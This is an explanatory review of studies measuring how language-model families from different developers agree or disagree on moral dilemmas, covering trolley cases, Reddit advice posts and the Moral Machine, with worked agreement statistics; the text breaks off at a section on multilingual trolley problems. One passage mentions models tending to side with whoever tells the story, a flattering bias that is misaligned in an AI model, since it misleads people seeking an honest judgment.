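# Disagreement between AI model families on contested moral questions

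## What is compared and how agreement is measured

Large language models from different companies, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes answer the same moral question differently. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models from five developers two well-known cases from moral philosophy. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. All five models judged pulling the lever permissible. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also judged the push permissible, but the models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

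Splits like this may reflect a lasting difference between developers' models, or they may be an accident of a few cases and one way of asking. But *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that ten American and Chinese models favour the same values in almost exactly the same proportions, and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that models' preferences over states of the world become more alike as the models get larger. These results can all be true because the researchers measured different things.

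### Families, verdicts and dilemmas

A model family is every size and version that one developer has released in a line of models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. A verdict is the judgment a model gives or the option it chooses on one case, such as "permissible" or "option B".

Philosophers use two ways of judging to explain intuitions about the two trolley cases. Consequentialist judgment is based on outcomes, which are the same in both cases, five lives against one. Deontological judgment is based on duties and rules that outcomes do not override. One such rule, against using a person merely as a means, distinguishes the cases because the worker on the side track dies as a side effect, whereas the stranger's body is used to stop the trolley. The loop case falls between these two. The bystander only pulls a lever, but the side track rejoins the main line, so the trolley would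 still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Madur's five models split three to two on this case, with Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen (Alibaba's model) judging it permissible to pull the lever.

The labels "consequentialist" and "deontological" describe single judgments better than they describe models. Madur also asked each model to name the ethical framework behind its answer. On the switch case, all five chose "utilitarian", which is a form of consequentialism, but on the footbridge case four of the same five chose "deontological". At least on these cases, the families differ in the point at which a rule overrides the number of lives at stake.

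Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, distinguished low-ambiguity from high-ambiguity moral scenarios, and much later work follows this distinction. In a low-ambiguity scenario, one action is clearly preferable, as when a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or run him over. In a high-ambiguity scenario, neither action is clearly preferable, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. They built both sets on ten rules of common morality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". For the low-ambiguity set, they paired a harmless action with one that breaks a rule, and kept the 687 scenarios that a majority of three annotators judged clear. For the high-ambiguity set, they paired two actions that are both open to objection, wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had a language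 model generate more in the same style, and kept 680 after reading through them. "Ambiguous" here means that common rules do not settle the case, so assisted suicide is not a low-ambiguity case even though many people hold firm views on it.

One shortcut is to call a case contested when the models split on it. The models then disagree on contested cases by definition, so only the size and pattern of the split can be informative.

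Researchers who collect verdicts in bulk mostly use forced choice, which allows only the listed options. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world and instruct the model to respond with only "A" or "B". Forced choice makes answers easy to count but hides hesitation. All five of Madur's models permitted the switch, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence 3 out of 5, while GPT-5.5 rated its own 5. Forced choice can also produce verdicts that models would not otherwise give. Scherrer and colleagues had to instruct some models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave models stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When they removed the instructions and the list of labels, 21% of the responses to the unaltered stories contained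 no verdict.

### Three senses of agreement

The most direct kind of agreement is agreement on verdicts, where two models choose the same option when given the same case. The footbridge split is a disagreement on verdicts.

A value profile summarizes a model's choices over many cases. Huang and colleagues turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 four-option questions. Each option in a question represents a different value from a set of ten, which includes security, benevolence and power. For each model, they calculated how often it chose each value and subtracted the 10% expected from random choice. They then compared the models' lists of ten numbers using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together. The correlations were between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, and ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 among 47 human participants. Some of the human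 variation is noise, since each person answered about 110 scenarios while nearly all the models answered the full set in five wordings.

Two models can have identical profiles and still give different verdicts. For example, two models might each choose honesty over loyalty in 60 of 100 cases where those values conflict. Their profiles would match, but if one chose honesty in cases 1 to 60 and the other in cases 41 to 100, they would give the same verdict in only 20 cases. Nothing suggests that real models differ in such an extreme way, but profiles alone can't rule it out.

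Elicited utilities are a different kind of summary. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes ("You receive a pet parrot" is one) and asked models to choose between pairs of them, swapping the order of the options to cancel any habit of picking the first. They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

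P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, x wins about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it wins half the time. The fitted averages form one long list per model, and the researchers compared lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

Cosine similarity is most sensitive to outcomes with large utilities, good or bad. Suppose one model assigns six outcomes the utilities 3, 2, 0.2, 0.1, −2 and −3, and another assigns the same utilities with the middle two swapped. Their cosine similarity is 0.9996. Yet the models tend to favor opposite options when choosing between those two outcomes, and a hard dilemma is plausibly a choice between options to which a model assigns similar utilities.

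Agreement on verdicts does not measure agreement on reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 judge 500 short moral items and, for many of them, pick the principles behind the judgment from a fixed list. On average, two of these models gave the same final label on 91.2% of items. The overlap in principles (those both models picked, divided by those either picked) was 0.687 in everyday cases of right and wrong and 0.478 in cases about duties and excuses. This is lower than label agreement partly because matching a selection from ten principles is harder than matching a yes or no. The reasons the models gave may also differ from whatever produced their labels. Still, two models that reject the same act on different grounds may well disagree about a new case where only one of those grounds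 applies.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two models give the same verdict. It is easy to interpret, but it overstates agreement between models that give one verdict most of the time. Suppose two models judge 100 cases as follows.

| | Model B: permissible | Model B: not permissible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: permissible | 67 | 13 | 80 |
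| Model A: not permissible | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They match on 67 + 7 = 74 cases, a raw agreement of 0.74. But each model answers "permissible" 80% of the time, so even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other they would both permit 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

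κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean that two models agree less often than expected by chance. The table shows why kappa is 0.19 here. Each model rejects 20 cases, but only 7 of them are the same, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

If each model had answered "permissible" in half the cases, the same raw agreement of 0.74 would have given a chance level of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.48. This reflects a known oddity of kappa, which can be low when one verdict dominates even if the models rarely differ. "Chance" is used loosely here and doesn't imply that the models are guessing. It is safest to read the raw figure and kappa together, and to compare kappas only between sets of cases with a similar mix of verdicts.

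Kappa compares two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters and works even when some answers are missing. Calculating alpha requires two rates. The first is how often different models' verdicts on the same case differ, and the second is how often verdicts would differ if paired at random across all the cases. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the first rate to the second, so, like kappa, it is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the two models in the table, alpha is also about 0.19.

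When several models answer a two-option question, some of them must agree, so raw agreement cannot fall to zero. Five models form ten pairs. A four-to-one split leaves six pairs in agreement and a three-to-two split leaves four, so average pairwise agreement is at least 0.4. Clear cases raise the average further. If the five models agree on 80 cases and split three to two on another 20, their average pairwise agreement is 0.88, even though they are as divided as possible on a fifth of the cases.

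### When a difference belongs to a family

A difference between two models means little unless it exceeds each model's own variation. Models usually produce text with some randomness, so a model can give a different verdict when asked the same question again. Two models with identical tendencies on every case would disagree with each other as often as one of them disagrees with itself when asked twice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models about each of 2,939 stories three times. The share of stories on which a model's three verdicts were not all the same ranged from about 4% for GPT-4.1 to 13% for DeepSeek V3. Different models disagreed with each other on 29% of stories on average, and the closest pair disagreed on 23%. These are older models, but the gap is too wide for randomness to explain. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because a model has more chances to change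 its verdict when asked three times than when asked twice.

Repeating a question word for word is a weak test, because the difference should also recur when the wording changes. In the same experiment, trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, but retelling a story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, which is not far below the rate of disagreement between models. Scherrer and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over six forms of every scenario, using three phrasings with the two actions in either order. If one family permits harmful means more often than another under one wording, it should do so under the others, even if the rate for both moves up or down. The difference should also persist across versions, since developers replace their models often and a split that disappears with the next release reflects one model rather than the family.

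Last, models from different developers have to disagree more than models from the same developer. Two Claude models also disagree with each other, and if they do so as often as a Claude and a GPT model, the developer doesn't explain the disagreement. The evidence on this is thin. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models generalise deep values or shallow preferences, found that pairs from the same developer gave the same answer on 76.8% of questions and pairs from different developers on 72.2%. After a regression that allowed for some models being more agreeable with everyone, the gap was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.8). Models from the same developer were therefore slightly more alike, but the test was not built around moral dilemmas. Many studies don't allow this comparison. Madur tested one model per developer, as did van Nuenen and Sachdeva,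 so a split in either study could reflect a difference between developers or only between the particular models tested.

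## Surveys of short dilemmas

The most direct way to compare model families is to give many models the same short dilemmas and count how often their answers match. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues ran an early large survey of this kind, called MoralChoice. On ambiguous scenarios, some groups of models had almost unrelated preferences, but several of the most capable models of the time, from three developers, mostly preferred the same actions.

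### The MoralChoice survey

The survey covered 28 models from seven companies, ranging from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. Instead of recording one verdict per scenario, Scherrer and colleagues estimated how likely each model was to choose each action. For each of the survey's six question forms, they collected ten answers to every ambiguous scenario and five to every clear one. A set of rules then matched each answer to one of the two actions. The choice probability is the average over the forms:

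p(action) = 1/6 × the sum, over the six forms, of (answers choosing the action / valid answers)

Suppose a model refuses to assist in a suicide in all ten answers under four of the six forms, but in only five of ten under the other two. Its probability of refusing is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 6, or about 0.83. Probabilities distinguish strong disagreement from weak. Two models at 0.45 and 0.55 barely differ, but they would count as opposed if each had to give a single verdict.

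On the clear scenarios, most models gave the commonsense action a high probability. The exceptions often involved sport or games. For instance, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball or to take a shortcut in a marathon. Several of the smallest models were also unsure, in some cases because their answers changed with the order of the options.

Most models were close to undecided on the ambiguous scenarios, as one would expect if neither action is clearly better. Seven models, including GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2, had clear preferences, with an average split of about 80 to 20 between the two actions.

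Scherrer and colleagues then checked whether models with firm preferences had the same ones. They kept the models whose answers were fairly certain and consistent across question forms, and correlated their choice probabilities over the ambiguous scenarios. The models fell into two groups, one containing only commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere, and the other containing the open-source models and two commercial ones from AI21 Labs. In the first group, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models all correlated with each other at 0.75 or higher. None of those four correlated above 0.28 with any model in the second group.

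The type of training seems to have mattered more here than the developer. The developers of the open-source models had trained them only on academic collections of tasks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had also trained theirs on human preferences between answers. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that this preference training produced the shared leanings on ambiguous cases. They could not test this, and Google had not disclosed whether it had also trained PaLM 2 on such preferences.

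A correlation of 0.75 also allows more disagreement than it may seem to. If two models each chose the first action in half of the scenarios, and always gave the same answer when a scenario was repeated, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that they gave opposite answers on 85 of the 680 scenarios, or 12.5%.

Some of the agreement between models may come from scenarios that are less ambiguous than their label. Annotators confirmed that one action was preferable in the clear scenarios, but nobody checked in the same way that people split on the ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous scenario on which the four models strongly agreed, a friend has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work, and the choice is between telling the colleague and keeping quiet. Many people would probably find that choice fairly easy.

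Researchers still use these scenarios, but they don't always separate the two sets. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures the similarity of two models by their share of matching choices over all 1,367 scenarios, and gives a baseline of about 49.4% for two random policies. That baseline is easy to beat, because two models that agreed on all 687 clear scenarios and chose at random on the other 680 would match about 75% of the time.

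### Five families in 2026

Madur surveyed much newer models on 100 scenarios and separated those on which the models agreed from the rest. Fifteen are trolley problems and similar cases, 25 are based on moral foundations theory (which groups moral concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and ten are contemporary policy dilemmas. Another 20 are ten cases in two wordings each, and the last 30 are ten cases in three versions each, which vary details such as a person's race, age or occupation. That makes about 70 separate cases. Madur wrote all the scenarios, drawing on the philosophical literature, and had no outside panel check them.

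The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each answered every scenario three times in an instant mode and three times in a reasoning mode, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Madur took the majority of the three answers in each mode as the model's verdict.

Overall agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 in instant mode (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.86) and 0.79 with reasoning. In instant mode, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. Alpha on the other 21 was only 0.08, which Madur describes as near chance.

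This description makes the models sound more divided than they were. On the disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. Madur takes this to mean that the disagreements are typically three-to-two or four-to-one splits "rather than single-rater outliers". But a four-to-one split is a single outlier. It leaves six pairs in agreement, while a three-to-two split leaves four, so if k of the 21 scenarios are four-to-one splits,

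6k + 4(21 − k) = 5.4 × 21

which gives k ≈ 15. In roughly 15 of the 21 disputed scenarios, then, one model differed from the other four.

Alpha is low on this set largely because the set excludes every unanimous case. Without unanimous cases, alpha for five models can't exceed about 0.2, which it would reach if all 21 scenarios were four-to-one splits and the two verdicts were equally common overall. If all were three-to-two splits, it couldn't exceed about −0.2. Madur acknowledges that the contrast between the two sets is partly mechanical. A better comparison is with repeated tosses of five coins, discarding the unanimous results. A third of the remaining tosses would be expected to split four-to-one, which is seven of 21. The models produced about twice as many four-to-one splits, so they agreed more than chance would predict even on the cases that divided them.

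Madur reports whether each model judged the act permissible in 13 of the disputed scenarios. The table lists these verdicts and labels each case only by topic.

| Scenario | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Loop | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Self-sacrifice | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Child vs. adults | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
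| Autonomous vehicle | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Animal research | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Effective-altruism trade-off | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inheritance tax | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Academic cheating | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Flag desecration | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Consensual cannibalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Body-part commerce | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
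| Parent's crimes | no | yes | no | no | no |

In nine of the 13 cases, one model dissented alone. Claude did so three times, Gemini and DeepSeek twice each, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen once each. The other four cases split three to two, with Claude and GPT-5.5 on one side and the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, on the other. Gemini joined the Chinese models on the two trolley cases and joined Claude and GPT-5.5 on flag desecration and body-part commerce. Across all 13 cases, DeepSeek agreed with Qwen ten times and with Claude only four times. Four splits are too few to establish a national pattern, but they suggest that the Chinese models may be stricter about harmless acts that offend loyalty or sanctity, and that Claude and GPT-5.5 may be stricter about sacrificing one person for others.

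Gemini's verdicts fit the models' own labels for their reasoning. Gemini labeled its reasoning utilitarian in about 59% of answers, compared with 43% for DeepSeek and 30% for GPT-5.5 in instant mode.

Madur's discussion mentions ticking-bomb torture, heritable gene editing, autonomous weapons and predictive policing as disputed subjects, but none of these appears in the itemised list of 21 disputed dilemmas. The list includes only one of the ten contemporary dilemmas, which concerns AI safety and the race for capability. If the list is right, five models from five developers gave the same verdicts on the other nine, which are policy questions that divide people. In some of the textbook cases, the models may agree because they are repeating the usual answer. All five have almost certainly seen discussions of the trolley problem in training.

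### What reasoning changed

Reasoning brought the models closer together on the 21 disputed scenarios. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, and alpha from 0.08 to 0.23. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur calls the effect directional. The test on these counts gave a p-value of 0.026, which would not remain significant after correction for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study, and the confidence interval for the rise in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36. Three of the 21 scenarios are versions of a single case about killing an abuser.

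Selection is also a problem, because Madur chose these scenarios for the models' disagreement on them in instant mode. If some of that disagreement was accidental, a fresh set of answers would contain less of it even if reasoning had no effect (regression to the mean). For the same reason, a few of the 79 unanimous scenarios should split, and four did, with a different model dissenting each time. Across all the scenarios, alpha hardly changed.

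Qwen changed its verdict between the two modes on nine scenarios, DeepSeek on eight, GPT-5.5 on six, and Claude and Gemini on one each. Of these 25 changes, four broke up unanimous cases and 21 fell on disputed ones. Many of those 21 must have been dissenters joining the majority, since a change by a randomly chosen model would usually turn a four-to-one split into a three-to-two split. Either genuine convergence or lone dissents that were flukes to begin with would produce this pattern. Flukes are probably not the whole explanation, because no model's three answers within a mode differed on more than seven of the 100 scenarios. A second run in instant mode would have shown how much of the rise in agreement to expect without reasoning.

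The models also differed widely in how much they reasoned. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and Qwen used 2,639. Models that used more tokens did not consistently change more verdicts. Gemini used 532 on average and changed one verdict, whereas GPT-5.5 used 84 and changed six. All five models changed the ethical framework they named on between 9% and 19% of scenarios, more often than they changed the verdict.

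### Agreement on labels and on grounds

Machidon and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models for principles as well as verdicts, because high agreement on verdicts can hide different reasons. The 500 items came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgment questions, with 100 on each of five topics: everyday wrongs, duties and excuses, justice, welfare, and character. The models' average agreement on labels was 91.2%, and their Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.815.

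Five human annotators, with three assigned to each item, agreed with one another on 88.1% of labels (kappa 0.755). They differed much more in the principles they chose as reasons. The overlap between two annotators' principles was 0.420 in cases of everyday wrongdoing and 0.265 in cases about duties and excuses. The overlap between the three companies' models was higher, at 0.687 and 0.478. The annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so a more varied group might have differed even more.

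The divergence in the paper's title is mostly between models and people. In one item, the question is "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the excuse is that the speaker stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. In another item, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer for selling him a nice truck. The annotators found this reasonable, but Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all found it unreasonable.

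The one sign of a difference between families is that Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the annotators' than Claude's was, although the two matched the annotators' majority label almost equally often (Claude on 88.9% of items, Gemini on 88.7%). These results support only limited conclusions because Machidon and colleagues chose short, clear items, such as a dispute about an excuse for not walking the dog, which leave families little room to disagree.

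### Everyday conflicts

Models agree much less when the cases are longer and come from real life. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested seven models on 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or reply that they needed more information.

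In one post, the narrator's sister, who has social anxiety, asks her to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception. The shop keeps it locked up, so the buyer has to ask an assistant. The narrator tells her sister to go in herself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the narrator, as did the top comment on Reddit. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 sided with the narrator, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both sisters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked this post because it produced so many different verdicts. On most posts, between three and five of the seven models agreed.

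Each model answered the whole set three times (twice for GPT-4), and alpha measured how closely its answers agreed with each other and with those of other models. Self-consistency ranged from 0.37 for Llama 2 to 0.89 for Claude Haiku. Between different models, the highest alpha was 0.33, for Claude Haiku and PaLM 2, and the lowest was −0.64, for Claude Haiku and Mistral. Every model agreed with itself more than with any other model, so random variation can't explain the differences between models.

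Alpha is negative when two models favour different labels, because their verdicts then match less often than verdicts drawn at random from a pool of both models' answers. Claude Haiku sided with the narrator in 87% of posts and Mistral in fewer than 8%, since Mistral mostly blamed both parties or neither. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79% of posts. This is a real difference in behaviour, though it may reflect how small models handle a list of five labels more than their views of particular quarrels. Alpha also makes the better models look further apart than they were, because they favoured the same label. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 both sided with the narrator in nearly nine posts out of ten, and with labels that lopsided, an alpha of 0.33 corresponds to matching verdicts on roughly 85% of posts.

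Two companies had two models each, so these results also allow a small test of whether the developer matters. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.31, almost the same as the 0.32 for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma had an alpha of −0.08. Models from the same developer therefore did not always give similar verdicts, but each company's two models differ greatly in capability, so this is not a fair test of the developer's effect.

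Larger and newer models still disagreed on cases that divided people. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 3,272 posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. Selecting cases by human disagreement avoids the circularity in Madur's disputed set. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 66.1% of these posts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 53.6%, and Claude and Gemini on 53.0%.

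Much of this disagreement arises because some models blame the narrator more readily than others. When the researchers paired GPT-4.1 with Claude, GPT-4.1 sided with the narrator in 78.8% of posts and Claude in 55.6%. The two must therefore differ on at least 23% of posts, which is about two-thirds of their disagreement. Gemini was the harshest and blamed the narrator alone in about a third of posts. Claude and Gemini sided with the narrator about equally often, but they disagreed partly because Claude blamed the narrator alone less often than Gemini did and chose the remaining labels more often.

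The models also referred to different values. GPT-4.1 referred more often to personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while the other two referred more often to constructive or empathetic dialogue.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen then had pairs of models read each other's explanations and reconsider, for up to four rounds. This resolved most of the disagreements, leaving between 9% and 17% of posts unresolved. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. When paired with Claude, it did so on 3.1% of posts, while Claude did so on 28%. When paired with Gemini, it did so on 0.6%, while Gemini did so on 41%. Models that initially disagree may therefore differ in how readily they change their verdicts.

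### As human consensus falls

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, sorted 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum by the share of commenters who took the majority view, from 50% to 100%. This shows how models behave across the range from hard cases to easy ones. The researchers first had a language model rewrite the posts in neutral terms, partly because models tend to side with whoever is telling the story and partly because they may have memorized posts from their training data.

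For each dilemma, the researchers collected as many judgments from each model as there were from human commenters, about 32 on average. They then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts from the model and the commenters. If 60% of commenters found an act acceptable and a model did so in 90% of its answers, the gap would be 0.30. The researchers tested ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for Claude and larger for the rest.

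The gap was small where nearly all the commenters agreed, and grew as they became more divided. It reached about 0.34 for the GPT models on dilemmas that split people almost evenly. Since the human share there is close to one half, the models' answers still favored one verdict by about 84 to 16. The confident models in Scherrer and colleagues' study split their answers in nearly the same proportion on ambiguous scenarios.

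Russo and colleagues found that the models' reasons were similarly narrow. The models' ten most-mentioned values made up 81.6% of all their value mentions, and autonomy alone made up 22.3%. The commenters' top ten made up 35.2%. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models relied on common human values but neglected the less common ones.

These studies mainly compare models with people, but they also bear on disagreement between families. If each model settles on one verdict when people are divided, different models could settle on opposite ones. Russo and colleagues also built a "council" that took each answer from one of the ten models, chosen at random. If the models had favoured opposite verdicts in equal numbers, the council's answers would have split almost evenly, and its gap on evenly divided dilemmas would have been close to zero. The gap was about 0.30, only slightly smaller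 than for the GPT models alone. The first version of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) adds that the favoured verdict in these cases was usually "acceptable".

The models therefore mostly leaned the same way. A gap of 0.30 means the council's answers split about 80 to 20, so two drawn at random would match about 68% of the time. This estimate is rough because it is based on an average and the council included several models from the same developers. It is close to the 66% agreement between GPT-4.1 and Claude on Sachdeva and van Nuenen's contested posts, and well below the roughly 90% that newer models reached on Madur's and Machidon's short cases.

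## Experiments on who should be saved

Survey dilemmas differ in many ways, so when two models disagree, it is seldom clear which detail caused the disagreement. Some researchers instead generate life-and-death choices in which they systematically vary a few details, such as the ages of the people at risk. Most of the larger models in these experiments chose to save more lives over fewer and people over pets. They differed on whether to save passengers or pedestrians, how much age and lawbreaking should count, and whether a patient's children should affect the choice. Two models from the same developer often differed as much as models from different developers.

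### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, asked people which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. It collected about 40 million judgments from 233 countries. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned the experiment's pictures into text for language models. In one scenario, the car can drive on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The model has to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2".

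Takemoto generated 50,000 scenarios that randomly varied nine details, because a single verdict on this scenario wouldn't show whether age, the red signal or the passengers' place in the car made the difference. Six of the details describe who is in each group: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether they are pedestrians or passengers, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Over thousands of scenarios, the other details roughly cancel out, leaving the effect of the one being studied.

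The measure of that effect is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in a group's chance of survival when one attribute changes. Suppose a model judges 1,000 scenarios with a younger group on one side and an older group on the other, and spares the younger group in 750 of them. A group's chance of survival is 75% if it is young and 25% if it is old, so the AMCE of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, about the same as for the human participants. If p is the share of scenarios in which a model spares the younger group, then

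AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An AMCE of 0.9 means the model spares one side in 95% of cases, and a negative value means it favors the other side.

The formula also gives a minimum for how often two models disagree. If their AMCEs for an attribute are 0.5 and −0.4, they spare the first side in 75% and 30% of cases, so they must give opposite verdicts in at least 45% of them. An AMCE near zero may mean that the model is indifferent, answers at random, or has strong preferences that cancel out across scenarios.

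Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 saved larger groups over smaller ones and humans over pets. PaLM 2 favored pedestrians and Llama 2 favored passengers. GPT-4 leaned toward law-abiding and higher-status people more than GPT-3.5 did.

PaLM 2 also had a slight preference for saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often answered incorrectly that they would result in fewer deaths. The apparent preference was therefore at least partly a mistake about how many people would die, rather than an unusual value.

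Llama 2 gave no clear choice in about 20% of scenarios, and Takemoto excluded those scenarios. He also tested a larger Llama 2 model but left it out because it gave almost no valid answers. The results therefore cover only models that gave clear choices, and only the scenarios in which they did.

### Fifty-two models

A year later, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. The table lists AMCEs from the article's text, where some of the figures for humans are rounded inconsistently.

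| Models | More lives | Humans over pets | Lawful over unlawful | Pedestrians over passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.6–0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, later versions | – | 0.2 | about 0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | over 0.9 | over 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o and o1, without the "mini" models | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | over 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 3 Opus and 3.5 Haiku | – | 0.9 | – | −0.4 |
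| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 0.8 | over 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, first two versions | 0.4–0.8 | over 0.7 | – | −0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, third version | 0.4–0.8 | over 0.7 | – | 0.7 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, 70B | – | 0.5–0.6 | 0.5 | – |

Models agreed most on the first two attributes. The exceptions were mainly small models. For example, Google's two smaller Gemma 2 models favored the smaller group (−0.4), and the smallest Llama models slightly favored pets.

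On age, the later GPT-3.5 versions were neutral, and the GPT-4o models spared the younger group in about 60% of cases (an AMCE of 0.2), compared with 75% for people. On social status, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored lower-status people (−0.3), while human participants and two early Gemma models (7B and 1.1 7B) favored higher-status people to the same degree (0.3). On fitness, the models mostly agreed with each other but not with the human participants. People slightly favored athletes over overweight characters (0.2), whereas GPT-4 (−0.1), Gemini (−0.3) and some Claude models (about −0.5) favored the overweight characters.

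The models disagreed most over whether to spare passengers or pedestrians, but their choices did not divide by company. OpenAI's full-size models consistently favored pedestrians, while Anthropic and Google each had models on both sides. Claude 3 Opus favored passengers, but Claude 3 Haiku, from the same generation, favored pedestrians. After an update, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from sparing pedestrians in about 15% of cases to sparing them in about 85% (its AMCE rose from −0.7 to 0.7).

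Across all nine attributes together, bin Ahmad and Takemoto also found groups of similar models from different developers. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were relatively close to the human participants and to each other. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet were far from them, on the same side as the early Gemini 1.5 Flash models. Knowing only that a model came from Anthropic or Google was not enough to predict its answer about passengers.

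The study's main measure is each model's distance from the human AMCEs, which was 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4 and 1.2 for Claude 3 Opus. Among open-source models, larger ones tended to be closer to the human AMCEs (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). This measure doesn't show how much the models differ from each other, because two models that are each 1.0 away from the human AMCEs could have identical preferences or be as far as 2.0 apart.

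The experiment also measured whether models prefer to stay on course or swerve, but the article does not describe how families differed.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The wording of a dilemma may affect a model's answer as much as the choice it presents. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues noticed that models reacted to the word "swerving" as opposed to "keeping going", so they left out the car's maneuver and listed only the two groups the car could save. Otherwise, an apparent disagreement between models about action and inaction might have come from how they responded to the wording.

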